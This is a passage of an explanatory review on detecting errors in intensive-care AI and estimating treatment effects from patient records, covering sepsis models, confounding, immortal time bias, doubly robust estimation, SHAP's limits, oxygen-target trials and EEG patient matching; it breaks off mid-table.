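# Detecting errors in clinical AI reasoning during use, and interpretable causal inference in intensive care

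## Predictions, treatment effects and errors in intensive care AI

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a prediction, diagnosis or treatment recommendation for a particular patient. Much of the research on these systems concerns intensive care units, where staff record vital signs, laboratory results and drug doses around the clock and often have to choose a treatment before they know how the illness will progress. Researchers have tried to detect these systems' errors during use and to estimate the effects of treatments from past records. They have also studied how doctors respond to automated advice and to the explanations that come with it.

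Doctors also make mistakes without software. *AI-assisted human clinical reasoning in the ICU* cites estimates that more than 40% of patients who enter intensive care through the emergency department have had a diagnostic error. A system that makes errors may therefore be worth using if its users can tell when to doubt it.

### Intensive care records, sepsis and vasopressors

Most of this research uses a few public databases, especially the MIMIC series. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the latest generation, which contains de-identified measurements, orders, diagnoses, treatments and free-text notes from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The database covers about 365,000 people and 94,000 intensive care stays, according to *M3*, a paper on software for querying it in ordinary language.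 Staff entered these data during ordinary care. A lactate test appears in the record because a doctor was worried enough to order one, and a large drug dose because someone judged that the patient needed it.

Researchers rely heavily on these databases. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death or other outcomes in adults with sepsis in intensive care, and 69 of them used MIMIC data. These data come from one Boston hospital, so its practices can be reflected in models across the literature.

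Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. In its most dangerous form, septic shock, the blood vessels widen and blood pressure falls so low that organs receive too little blood. Doctors give fluid first, but only about half of patients respond to it, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. The next step is a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels.

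The international *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), published by the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), name norepinephrine as the first vasopressor. They set an initial target for mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat) of 65 mm Hg, or 60 to 65 mm Hg for patients aged 65 and over. They suggest adding a second drug, vasopressin, when the norepinephrine dose keeps rising. Norepinephrine can disturb the heart's rhythm and deprive tissues of blood, and the best starting dose and time for either drug remain unclear. Developers have tried to answer these questions with software such as the AI Clinician, which learned dosing rules from patient records.

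### When an output can be found wrong

A prediction concerns something that has yet to happen, such as a patient's 70% chance of going into septic shock within six hours. Staff will know by then whether the patient went into shock, but testing the probability takes outcomes from many patients, perhaps a thousand. Among patients given a 70% chance, about 70% should go into shock (calibration), and patients who go into shock should have had higher scores than those who do not (discrimination). The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

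The measured performance of a warning system can depend heavily on when its predictions were made. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) scored its agent's deterioration alerts against events in MIMIC-IV and accepted any alert within two hours before or after the event, so a late alert could still count as a hit. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) reports Kamran and colleagues' findings on the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely known commercial product. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, 0.62 over those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 over those made before clinicians had ordered a first culture, lactate test, antibiotic or fluid. The model seems to have been relying partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

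Predictions are even harder to check when people act on them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a correct warning of low blood pressure in a patient with sepsis. The doctors give fluid and hydrocortisone, the pressure does not fall, and the warning is counted as a false alarm. Conversely, if a unit withholds an artificial lung from patients whose predicted survival is under 10%, more of them die, which makes the model look accurate.

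van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can keep or even improve its AUROC after deployment while its use harms patients. Their hypothetical example comes from cancer care. A hospital reserves palliative radiotherapy for patients with a good predicted survival, which means those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who would have gained most now go without and die sooner. The gap in survival between the two groups widens and the model's ranking looks better than before. Its predictions were accurate all along; the decision that the hospital based on them was wrong.

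A diagnosis of sepsis is a claim about a patient's present condition that is checked against later evidence, but that evidence is not definitive. SCCM's guidelines warn against ruling sepsis in or out on any single test, and *Point-of-care LPS-induced TNF-α release testing for early sepsis risk stratification* notes that early sepsis has no universally accepted gold standard. Researchers therefore ask doctors to judge each case afterwards. Navalkar, Garnacho-Montero and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for a company that sells a sepsis test, used a panel of three physicians for one group of patients in *Sequential Application of Time-Stratified Demographic, Vital, Clinical–Laboratory, and Microbiology Variables*. The physicians had not treated the patients, and they saw culture results that take one to three days to arrive. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among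 the three had earlier been measured at between 0.50 and 0.74, and was lowest when the suspected infection was in the lungs. This disagreement adds uncertainty to any error rate that is measured by comparing a diagnostic system with doctors' judgments.

A treatment recommendation, such as starting vasopressin now, cannot be fully checked in a single patient, even with the complete record. If the doctor follows the recommendation and the patient dies, the patient might have died without the drug too, or might have lived. No one can know, because only one of the two courses took place. The same uncertainty remains if the patient survives.

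### Treatment effects and the assumptions behind them

Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome with a treatment and Y(0) the same patient's outcome without it. The treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). One of the two outcomes is always missing, which is why *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls causal effects impossible to measure directly. Researchers can instead estimate an average effect over many patients. A randomized trial assigns treatment by chance, so the untreated group's outcomes can stand in for what would have happened to the treated group without treatment. An analyst using patient records has to argue that a comparison of patients comes close to such a trial, and this argument depends on three assumptions. In *Opportunities, challenges and future perspectives for target trial emulation in critical care*, Reep, Wils and Heunks (2025) explain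 these assumptions using the question of whether a patient on a ventilator that controls every breath should switch to assisted breathing as soon as he or she is ready, or a day or more later.

Conditional exchangeability means that, after adjustment for the right variables, patients who switched early and patients who switched late would have had similar outcomes under the same treatment. Sedation is one of these variables because deeply sedated patients tend to switch later and also stay on the ventilator longer for other reasons. Adjusting for everything in the record can remove part of the effect being studied. For example, a late switch can weaken the muscles, which delays removal of the breathing tube, so muscle weakness is part of how a late switch affects time on the ventilator.

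Positivity means that every kind of patient in the comparison had some chance of receiving either treatment. If no deeply sedated patient ever switched early, the records contain no information on how an early switch affects them.

The last assumption, consistency, requires a well-defined treatment. Staff can make the switch by changing the ventilator's mode, lowering its set breathing rate or cutting sedation. If these methods lead to different outcomes, switching has no single effect.

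Analysts can partly check positivity by looking for groups in the data in which nearly everyone or nearly no one received the treatment. They cannot verify exchangeability, because the data may not include the variable that would violate it. Published studies often fail to mention these assumptions. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 intensive care studies of treatments that change over time. Seven mentioned all three assumptions, and 54 did not mention positivity. A study that omits the assumptions may still give a correct estimate, but doctors have little basis for judging it.

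Positivity also becomes harder to satisfy as the number of treatment decisions grows. A patient's history can help evaluate a treatment rule only for as long as the doctors' decisions match the rule, so fewer histories qualify with each further decision. Smit and colleagues cite a learned treatment rule for sepsis where the data set of 3,855 patients gave an effective sample of only a few dozen for evaluating the rule.

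### Confounding by indication

Sicker patients are more likely both to receive a treatment and to die, which can make a helpful drug look harmful. This distortion is called confounding by indication. In this invented example, 100 patients received a drug and 100 did not.

| Patients | Deaths with treatment | Deaths without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
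| Mild illness | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Within each level of severity, treated patients died less often than untreated patients. The totals in the bottom row make the drug look harmful because 80 of the 100 treated patients were severely ill, compared with 20 of the 100 untreated patients.

Standardisation corrects the comparison by applying each group's death rates to the same mix of patients. Half of the 200 patients were severely ill and half mildly, so mortality would have been 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5% if everyone had received the drug, and 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30% if no one had. The standardised comparison therefore gives 7.5 fewer deaths per hundred patients with the drug, whereas the unadjusted comparison gave 15 more.

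Weighting the patients gives the same answer. Only one in five mildly ill patients received the drug, so each treated patient in that group counts five times. Four in five severely ill patients received it, so each of those treated counts 1.25 times. Both methods depend on the record of severity. SCCM's guidelines list mottled skin and an ashen look among the signs of unstable shock, but a doctor can act on such signs without entering them in a field that an analyst could use. If severity were not recorded, the analyst would have only the bottom row of the table.

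The same reversal appears in real records. *Causal inference on MIMIC-II*, a tutorial for the open software package ehrapy, compares 1,776 patients with and without an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery that measures blood pressure continuously. Mortality at 28 days was about 3 percentage points higher with the line. After adjustment for severity and other variables, the estimates from four methods were 2.6 to 4.9 points lower with the line, and all four confidence intervals included zero. The tutorial shows how easily the sign of a crude comparison can change, but it is weak evidence about arterial lines. One of the adjustment variables is length of stay in intensive care, which is unknown when the line goes in and is shortened by an early death. Reep and colleagues advise against adjusting for this sort of variable.

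Doctors adjust drugs such as vasopressors hour by hour. Low blood pressure prompts a higher dose, the dose changes the next pressure reading, and that reading guides the next dose, so blood pressure is both a result of earlier treatment and a reason for later treatment. Ordinary regression therefore gives a biased estimate of the drug's effect whether or not it adjusts for blood pressure. Statisticians have developed G methods for this problem, of which weighting is the most common. In Smit and colleagues' review, 16 studies reported a relative effect both with and without the additional adjustment these methods make. The adjustment reversed the direction of the estimated effect in three studies and moved the estimate closer to no effect in eight.

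### How to count what an error flag catches

An error flag is an automatic signal, given during use, that an output may be wrong. Sensitivity and positive predictive value measure how well it works. Sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that the flag marks, and positive predictive value is the share of marked outputs that are wrong.

In another invented example, 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a flag marks 40 of those 50 along with 95 of the 950 correct outputs. The flag's sensitivity is 80% (40 of 50), but only about 30% of the outputs it marks are wrong (40 of 135). A doctor who rechecks every marked output will therefore find that about seven in ten are correct. The 865 unmarked outputs still include 10 errors.

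When a system makes fewer errors, a smaller share of its flags are right, even if the flag itself has not changed. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong and the flag still marked 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, it would mark 8 errors and 99 correct outputs, so about 7% of flags would be right. Developers can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the flag will then miss more errors. Sepsis alarms involve the same trade-off. *SepsisLens* (2026), which presents an early-warning model, reports that detecting more events on MIMIC-IV can require many more false alarms. Outputs without a flag are also a risk, because people tend to accept automated advice and overlook the evidence against it (automation bias).

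Calculating either number requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Researchers can check predictions against outcomes, with the reservations above, and diagnoses against a panel's judgment. For treatment recommendations, they have to use a stand-in, such as a guideline or expert opinion. A flag that does well by that standard detects departures from the guideline or expert opinion, which may or may not be the recommendations that harm patients.

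### Interpretable methods and post hoc explanations

A doctor might also catch an error by looking at how the system reached its output, though how well this works depends on what the doctor can see. An interpretable method is one that lets a person directly follow and check how it gets from data to conclusion, such as a short decision tree or a score that adds points for age and blood pressure. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a second procedure produces afterwards, usually because the model is too complicated to follow. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, accept such explanations if developers test their stability, for instance by repeating the analysis on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, but want developers to keep simpler models as a benchmark.

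Some designs, such as SepsisLens, fall in between. SepsisLens splits its risk score into parts for each organ and measurement, and these parts belong to the model's own calculation. That does not guarantee that they match their labels. When the developers left out training on organ-level labels, the AUROC of the overall score barely changed, from 0.939 to 0.940, but the average AUROC of the organ scores fell from 0.940 to 0.567. A doctor who checked only the overall accuracy would not have seen that the organ scores had become little better than chance.

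The most common post hoc method in this field is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which divides a prediction among the inputs. *shapr* (2025) defines an input's share as the amount by which knowing its value changes the prediction, averaged over all combinations of the other inputs being known or unknown. Suppose a model puts the average patient's risk of death at 20%. For one patient, knowing only the lactate level raises the prediction to 30%, knowing only the vasopressor dose raises it to 40%, and knowing both raises it to 60%. Lactate adds 10 percentage points if it is known first and 20 if it is known second, so its share is 15. The vasopressor dose adds 20 or 30, so its share is 25. The two shares add up to the full rise of 40 points.

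SHAP correctly shows that the dose moved the prediction, but this does not mean that a lower dose would lower this patient's risk. The model has learned that patients on high doses often die, and they often die because doctors give high doses to the sickest patients. Treatment in the table above, where 33% of treated patients died, would move a prediction in the same way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the causal reading of feature attributions a pervasive failure and lists forms of it from published papers, including the claim that one input matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. An analyst needs a separate causal model and its assumptions to support such a claim.

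Of the 75 sepsis studies that Mazza and colleagues reviewed, 64 offered explanations of their models, most often using SHAP. Vasopressor exposure and lactate were among the influential inputs, but the reviewers caution that both may reflect severity, response to treatment or confounding by indication. Most of the explanations ranked inputs across all patients, and few studies linked them to treatment decisions or clinicians' actions. Only 27 of the 75 studies had tested their model on external data, three had evaluated one prospectively, and the reviewers judged 45 to be at high risk of bias.

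## Albumin and oxygen targets: effect estimates compared with randomized trials

Analysts can test a method for estimating treatment effects by applying it to a treatment that randomized trials have already studied. Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, did this for albumin, a blood protein that doctors sometimes add to the fluids they give for sepsis. The standard fluids, called crystalloids, are cheap and safe, but much of their volume leaks out of the blood vessels, and in theory albumin keeps more of it in. In pooled trials, adding albumin had no clear effect on deaths, so a sound analysis of the MIMIC-IV records should also show little or no effect.

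### The imagined trial

The study uses target trial emulation, in which analysts write down the randomized trial they would like to run and then imitate it with patient records.

| Part of the trial | Albumin study |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults with sepsis in intensive care, with at least 24 hours of follow-up |
| Intervention | Albumin and crystalloids in the first 24 hours |
| Control | Crystalloids alone in the first 24 hours |
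| Outcome | Death within 28 days |
| Time | Follow-up starts at the first crystalloids |

A loose definition of any of these can create an effect that does not exist. Doutreligne and colleagues used a clinical definition of sepsis rather than billing codes, which could have made albumin look better than it is. Albumin is expensive, so patients who received it are more likely to have a sepsis code, while patients on crystalloids may have one only if they were severely ill.

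Of 18,421 patients, 3,559 had received albumin. These patients were sicker on average. About 80% were on vasopressors, compared with 42% of the others, and they scored higher on SOFA, a scale of organ failure (6.9 against 5.7). But only 31% were emergency admissions, against 57% of the others, perhaps because many received albumin after planned surgery. The groups may therefore have differed in the kind of illness as well as its severity.

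### Immortal time bias

If an analysis starts follow-up before treatment and then groups patients by whether they later received albumin, everyone in the treated group must have survived until treatment. The resulting distortion is called immortal time bias.

In an invented example, albumin has no effect and 36 of 100 patients die. Twenty of them die in the first two days. On the third day doctors give albumin to half of the 80 survivors, and 8 patients in each half later die. An analyst who counts anyone given albumin within 72 hours as treated will find 8 deaths among 40 treated patients (20%) and 28 among 60 untreated patients (47%). All 20 early deaths fall in the untreated group, so albumin appears to halve mortality even though it has no effect.

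The bias shrinks when treatment starts sooner. If the doctors had chosen after a few hours, when only 4 patients had died, 16 of 48 treated patients (33%) and 20 of 52 untreated patients (38%) would have died.

In the albumin study, patients received albumin an average of only 6.7 hours after their first crystalloids. When Doutreligne and colleagues widened the treatment window from 24 to 72 hours, albumin looked markedly more effective. *Causal thinking for decision making on Electronic Health Records* (2023), a longer version of the study, reports the same shift with every statistical method they tried. Better statistical methods could not correct the error because it came from how the analysis sorted patients into groups.

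### Choosing the confounders

To decide which variables to adjust for, the team drew a diagram of cause and effect based on medical experts' beliefs. The analysis should adjust for confounders, which affect both the choice of treatment and the outcome. It should leave out variables that the treatment changes and variables that influence the treatment but not the outcome.

The main analysis adjusted for 24 variables. Leaving out the antibiotics barely changed the result, but leaving out the clinical measurements, such as lactate, blood pressure and the severity scores, biased it considerably. Adjusting only for age, sex, race, insurance and type of admission gave a result close to the unadjusted comparison.

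Some confounders in the diagram were missing from the database. Doutreligne and colleagues argue that severity scores and other recorded variables are partial proxies for them. This cannot be confirmed from the data, and the main evidence that the adjustment was good enough is that the final estimate agreed with the trials.

### A formula that tolerates one wrong model

The study compared five ways of making the adjustment. Some model the outcome, some model the choice of treatment, and the methods known as doubly robust model both. The team's preferred estimator was a doubly robust one, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). For each patient it calculates

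m₁(x) − m₀(x) + a × (y − m₁(x)) / e(x) − (1 − a) × (y − m₀(x)) / (1 − e(x))

and then averages the results over all patients. Here x stands for the patient's confounders, a is 1 if the patient received albumin and 0 if not, and y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not. The outcome model supplies m₁(x) and m₀(x), the predicted risks of death with and without albumin. The treatment model supplies e(x), the predicted probability of receiving albumin, known as the propensity score.

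The first part, m₁(x) − m₀(x), is the outcome model's estimate of the effect. The other two terms correct that estimate. For a treated patient, y − m₁(x) is the outcome model's error, and dividing it by e(x) gives more weight to patients who were unlikely to be treated. The last term does the same for untreated patients.

The invented drug trial in the previous section's table shows how the correction works. In that trial, the drug prevented 7.5 deaths per hundred patients. Suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts a 33% risk of death for everyone with the drug and 18% for everyone without it. On its own, the model would wrongly estimate that the drug causes 15 extra deaths per hundred.

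Among the 80 severely ill treated patients, this model predicts 26.4 deaths and 32 occurred, an error of 5.6. Among the 20 mildly ill treated patients, it predicts 6.6 deaths and 1 occurred, an error of −5.6. Dividing these errors by the propensity scores, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 7 and −28, which add up to −21 over 200 patients, or −10.5 per hundred. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 12 per hundred, which the formula subtracts. Applying both corrections to the model's estimate of 15 gives 15 − 10.5 − 12 = −7.5, the correct answer.

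If the outcome model is right but the treatment model wrongly assigns everyone a 50% chance of treatment, the answer is again −7.5. The predicted deaths equal the actual deaths in each group, so the errors add up to zero whatever their weights. If both models leave out severity, the formula returns the misleading 15. AIPW does not protect against a confounder missing from the records, because its absence can make both models wrong.

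### The albumin estimates beside the trials

Doutreligne and colleagues combined each method with either random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curved relationships, or simpler linear models. Their own estimates appear in charts, so they can be compared with the trial results mainly on the direction of the effect.

| Analysis | Effect of albumin on deaths within 28 days |
|---|---|
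| Pooled randomized trials | Odds ratio 0.93 (95% interval 0.80 to 1.08), no clear effect |
| AIPW with random forests | No effect |
| Doubly robust methods with linear models | Fewer deaths |
| Matching on propensity scores | Estimate too high to fit the trials |
| AIPW with random forests, 72-hour window | Markedly fewer deaths |

The first two rows agree, which is encouraging. But the team preferred random forests partly because their estimates were closer to the trial results. A team studying a treatment without trials would have to choose between the conflicting estimates on other grounds.

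A wide range of estimates would also agree with the trials. If 30% of patients die without albumin, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 4.5 fewer deaths per hundred patients to 1.6 more. A finding of no effect is also easier to match by luck than a large effect, because opposite biases can cancel. Unrecorded severity of illness would make albumin look worse, and any remaining immortal time would make it look better.

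### From the average to the patient

After their estimate of albumin's average effect matched the randomized trials, Doutreligne and colleagues used the same analysis to examine which patients benefit. They describe the match as validating the analysis for this purpose. Albumin appeared to help patients with septic shock, patients aged 60 or over and, to a smaller degree, men.

Matching a trial's average effect is weak validation for a model that predicts how treatment affects individual patients. For example, a treatment could have an average effect of zero in a trial with equal numbers of men and women. One model might predict that it prevents 5 deaths per hundred women and causes 5 per hundred men, while another predicts the reverse. Both would match the trial result exactly, but their predictions would imply opposite treatment decisions for every patient.

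Something similar happened with albumin, where the subgroup results came from a linear model fitted in the last step of the analysis. When the team used a random forest for that step instead, every subgroup appeared to do worse with albumin. They rejected the random forest estimates because they contradicted the average effect of zero, but this check could not confirm that the linear model's estimates were right.

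The subgroup findings need support from other studies, and there is some for septic shock. *Causal thinking for decision making on Electronic Health Records* cites a trial in which the relative risk of death with albumin was 0.87 (0.77 to 0.99) in patients with shock and 1.13 (0.92 to 1.39) in those without, although the investigators made this comparison after the fact. For age and sex, it cites an earlier observational study in which the differences were not statistically significant.

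### Individual effects of oxygen targets

Researchers can avoid confounding by looking for individual effects in randomized trials. Buell, Spicer and colleagues (2024) did this for oxygen targets in *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults*. Staff adjust a ventilator to keep a patient's blood oxygen saturation near a target, and trials had found no average difference between lower and higher targets.

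The team built its model with 1,682 patients from PILOT, a trial at one American hospital that assigned them to an oxygen saturation target of 90% or 98%. The inputs were characteristics recorded before the trial treatment began, such as age, diagnosis, heart rate and blood pressure. The algorithm, a form of boosted decision trees, first accounts for each patient's expected risk of death. It then models how the remaining differences between the two groups vary with patients' characteristics.

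The team tested the finished model on 965 patients from ICU-ROX, a trial in 21 units in Australia and New Zealand. The predicted effect of a lower oxygen target on a patient's risk of death ranged from a decrease of 27.2 percentage points to an increase of 34.4. The team divided the patients into thirds by predicted effect and compared deaths between the randomized groups within each third.

| Model's prediction | Deaths with lower target | Deaths with higher target | Difference in points (95% interval) |
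|---|---|---|---|
| Lower target better | 32.7% | 38.9% | −6.1 (−16.5 to 4.3) |
| Little difference | 28.7% | 28.5% | 0.2 (−9.6 to 10.0) |
| Higher target better | 32.9% | 19.9% | 13.0 (3.5 to 22.6) |

The differences follow the predicted order and vary significantly across the thirds (P = 0.02). This is much better evidence than a matched average, because the model came from one trial and its predictions held up in another on a different continent. UChicago Medicine's *Personalized oxygenation could improve outcomes for patients on ventilators* quotes an editorial by the critical care researcher Derek Angus: "If the results are true and generalizable, then the consequences are staggering."

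These results warrant caution, however. Only the last third has an interval that excludes zero. The model's C-for-benefit, which measures how often it correctly ranks pairs of patients by how much they benefited, was 0.55 (0.50 to 0.60), where 0.5 is chance. The model also did worse when the team built it on ICU-ROX and tested it on PILOT, instead of the reverse. Buell and colleagues attribute this to ICU-ROX having fewer patients.

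They also estimate that giving every patient the model's preferred target, instead of the randomly assigned one, would have lowered mortality by 6.4 percentage points (1.9 to 10.9). The death rates in the table suggest a smaller reduction. If everyone in the top and bottom rows had received the preferred target and died at the rate shown for it, and mortality in the middle third had not changed, overall mortality would have been about 27%, compared with 30% in the trial. Randomization had already assigned about half of the patients to the model's preferred target, so 6.4 points looks more like the difference in mortality between the preferred target and the opposite one.

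Even a successful test of this kind validates predictions only for groups of patients. For example, a patient with a predicted difference of 34 points belongs to the third of patients in which the measured difference was 13 points.

### Later tests of individual predictions

Currents' *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients* (2025) reports that the next large oxygen trial, UK-ROX, assigned 16,500 patients in 97 units to a saturation target of 90% or to usual care. The iccn newsletter's *the conservative oxygen hypothesis* reports that 35.4% of patients died within 90 days with the lower target and 34.9% with usual care. This average result doesn't show whether oxygen targets made no difference to anyone or helped some patients and harmed others.

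Buell and colleagues call for a trial that assigns oxygen targets according to a model's predictions, but none appears to have been published. An easier step would be to apply the existing model, unchanged, to the UK-ROX patients and repeat the comparison by thirds. Mega-ROX includes separate studies of patients with sepsis, brain injury and cardiac arrest. It has reached 40,000 participants, according to MRINZ, the New Zealand institute running it.

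Sepsis was more common among patients for whom the model recommended a higher target, but the meta-analysis *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)* finds emerging evidence that lower targets may help in sepsis. These findings do not directly contradict each other, since only 13% of the patients in the higher-target third had sepsis as their admitting diagnosis and the model's recommendations are based on many characteristics together. They are still a reason not to reduce the model to a simple rule for sepsis.

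Results from other fields are less encouraging. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, tested 17 methods on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, with about 40,000 patients in total. Both trials had found a small average benefit. The team fitted each method to part of the data and checked its individual predictions on the rest, and also tested models fitted on one trial against the other. No method was consistently reliable, even when the training and test patients came from the same trial. Aspirin may have about the same effect on most stroke patients, which would leave little variation to find, but the methods still estimated that some patients benefited and others did not.

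The choice of method can also affect whether an analysis finds that a treatment's effect differs between patients. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, a review, describes two analyses that applied the same type of algorithm to the same blood pressure trials. One found that the effect varied between patients and the other did not. In another case, the evidence changed with the random numbers used to start the algorithm. Buell and colleagues averaged five versions of their model with different starting numbers to reduce this instability.

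### High-flow oxygen at two hospitals

*Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care* (Lu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) estimated individual effects, without randomized data, of two treatments for patients who may soon need a breathing tube. High-flow oxygen delivers a fast stream through the nose, and non-invasive ventilation supports breathing with pressure, usually through a mask. The study used records from 1,956 intensive care stays at the University of California's San Diego hospital and 169 at its Irvine hospital.

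The team trained a neural network in San Diego to predict whether a patient would need a breathing tube under each treatment, and took the difference between the two predictions as the estimated effect. One stage of the model is meant to correct for unmeasured confounding, but the team says some may remain.

The network's AUROC for predicting intubation was 0.82 in San Diego and 0.63 in Irvine. After the team retrained the network on a quarter of the Irvine stays, about 42, its AUROC there rose to 0.73. The model recommended non-invasive ventilation for 69% of stays in San Diego and 30% in Irvine, and rated the treatments as practically equal for 10% of stays in San Diego and 59% in Irvine.

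Patients whose first treatment matched the model's preference generally did better. In Irvine, their odds of dying or going to a hospice were about 90% lower after adjustment, for both treatments. It is hard to believe that the choice between two forms of breathing support has such a large effect. The Irvine sample is small and includes the stays used for retraining, and most of the San Diego stays were in the original training data. Doctors may also have chosen the preferred treatment more often for patients who were likely to do well anyway. Lu and colleagues call the findings hypothesis-generating and do not claim that following the model caused the better outcomes.

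They used SHAP to rank the inputs by their influence on the estimated effect. The leading inputs in San Diego included a blood-clotting score, a heart-rate criterion, time in hospital before intensive care and recent anaesthetic or painkiller use. Those in Irvine included a change in the variation of red blood cell size, a kidney score and sodium. A few inputs were in the top ten at both sites, but at different ranks.

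The difference may be harmless, because many of these measurements reflect general severity, and two versions of a model can rely on different ones and still recommend the same treatment. It may also reflect real differences between the hospitals' patients, or confounding from local habits in choosing who gets a mask. With about 42 stays for retraining, some of it may be noise. SHAP cannot distinguish between these explanations. Running both versions on the same patients would be more informative, because wherever they recommended different treatments, at least one would be wrong.

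## Seizure-like brain activity: matched patients that neurologists could check

The albumin and oxygen analyses could be compared with randomized trials, but many questions in intensive care have no such trials, including whether epileptiform activity harms patients. Epileptiform activity includes seizures and seizure-like patterns on an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. More than half of critically ill patients who have an EEG show such activity.

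Patients with seizure-like brain activity tend to have poor outcomes. In *Interictal epileptiform activity in the acute stroke phase*, 20.3% of acute stroke patients with epileptiform activity died within 90 days, compared with 8.0% of those without it. Neurologists have long disagreed about why. If the activity itself damages the brain, doctors should treat it aggressively. But a badly injured brain may also produce more of it, and the drugs that suppress it, especially anaesthetics such as propofol, may also cause harm.

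### The loop between activity and drugs

Doctors give anti-seizure drugs when they see epileptiform activity on the EEG. The drugs reduce the activity, and doctors check the EEG again and adjust the dose. The activity and the drugs can each affect the patient's recovery, and the underlying illness affects all three. Blood pressure and vasopressors form the same kind of feedback loop.

A trial that directly tested how epileptiform activity affects patients would have to assign them different amounts of it and withhold drugs from all of them, which is neither possible nor ethical. In *Effects of epileptiform activity on discharge outcome in critically ill patients*, Parikh, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) instead used records from Massachusetts General Hospital. They estimated how many patients would die in hospital or be severely disabled at discharge if everyone had a given amount of activity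 and no drug treatment.

Of 1,514 patients admitted between 2011 and 2017, the team analyzed 995. They excluded 314 with missing background data, 197 whose EEG was too short or of poor quality, and 8 whose outcome was unknown. A neural network labelled every two-second segment of the EEG as epileptiform or not. The team calculated the share of epileptiform segments in each six-hour window of the first 24 hours, moving the window forward ten minutes at a time. A patient's peak burden is the highest share in any window, and the mean burden is the average over all windows. The outcome was the patient's discharge score on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The team counted a score of 4 or more as a poor outcome.

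### Estimating how each patient responds to drugs

Two patients with the same injury can respond differently to the same drug, and the one who responds poorly is likely to get more of it. The team therefore estimated each patient's responsiveness and adjusted for it as a confounder. An earlier version with a long supplement, Parikh, Hoffman and colleagues (2022), *Effects of Epileptiform Activity on Discharge Outcome in Critically Ill Patients*, gives the two equations. The first follows the concentration D of a drug in the blood:

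dD/dt = −D/κ + W

W is the rate at which staff give the drug, and κ depends on how long the drug lasts in the body. The team took these values from drug databases. The half-life is 20 minutes for propofol and 8 hours for levetiracetam, the most common anti-seizure drug in the study. The second equation links the concentrations to Z, the share of time with epileptiform activity:

Z = 1 − Σ D^N / (D^N + ED50^N)

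The sum has one term for each drug. ED50 is the concentration that halves the activity, and N sets how steeply the effect grows with concentration. If a patient receives a single drug and N is 2, a concentration of twice the ED50 removes 2²/(2² + 1) = 80% of the activity. A computer searches for the values of ED50 and N that best reproduce each patient's recorded activity from the recorded doses. A patient whose activity hardly changes at high doses gets a high ED50.

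### Matching with a learned distance

The next step was to find patients who were alike in these drug parameters and in 70 other characteristics, such as age, diagnosis and severity of illness. The study used a method called Matching After Learning to Stretch, which Parikh, Rudin and Volfovsky (2018), in *MALTS*, had developed for causal questions in general. In its interpretable form, the distance between patients a and b is

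d(a, b) = √(Σ m² (a − b)²) + Σ w [a ≠ b]

The first sum runs over measurements such as age. The second runs over categories such as diagnosis, and its bracket is 1 if the two patients differ in that category and 0 if they do not. Each variable has its own weight, m or w. With equal weights, irrelevant variables can outweigh the relevant ones. Researchers call this the toenail problem, because toenail length would count as much as a risk factor does.

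The algorithm learns the weights from one part of the data and forms the matched groups in the rest. To learn the weights, it predicts each training patient's outcome from the outcomes of other patients who received the same treatment. Each of these other patients counts in proportion to e^(−d), where d is their distance from the training patient, so a patient at distance 1 counts about seven times as much as one at distance 3. The algorithm chooses the weights that minimize the total prediction error plus a penalty for large weights.

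In this invented example, the patient of interest is 60 years old and has a severity score of 20. None of the six other patients received drugs. The algorithm has learned a weight of 1 for each point of severity and 0.1 for each year of age.

| Patient | Age | Severity | Activity | Outcome | Distance, equal weights | Distance, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20 | Low | Good | 10.0 | 1.0 |
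| B | 45 | 21 | Low | Poor | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| C | 61 | 28 | Low | Poor | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| D | 80 | 20 | High | Poor | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| E | 60 | 22 | High | Poor | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| F | 62 | 9 | High | Good | 11.2 | 11.0 |

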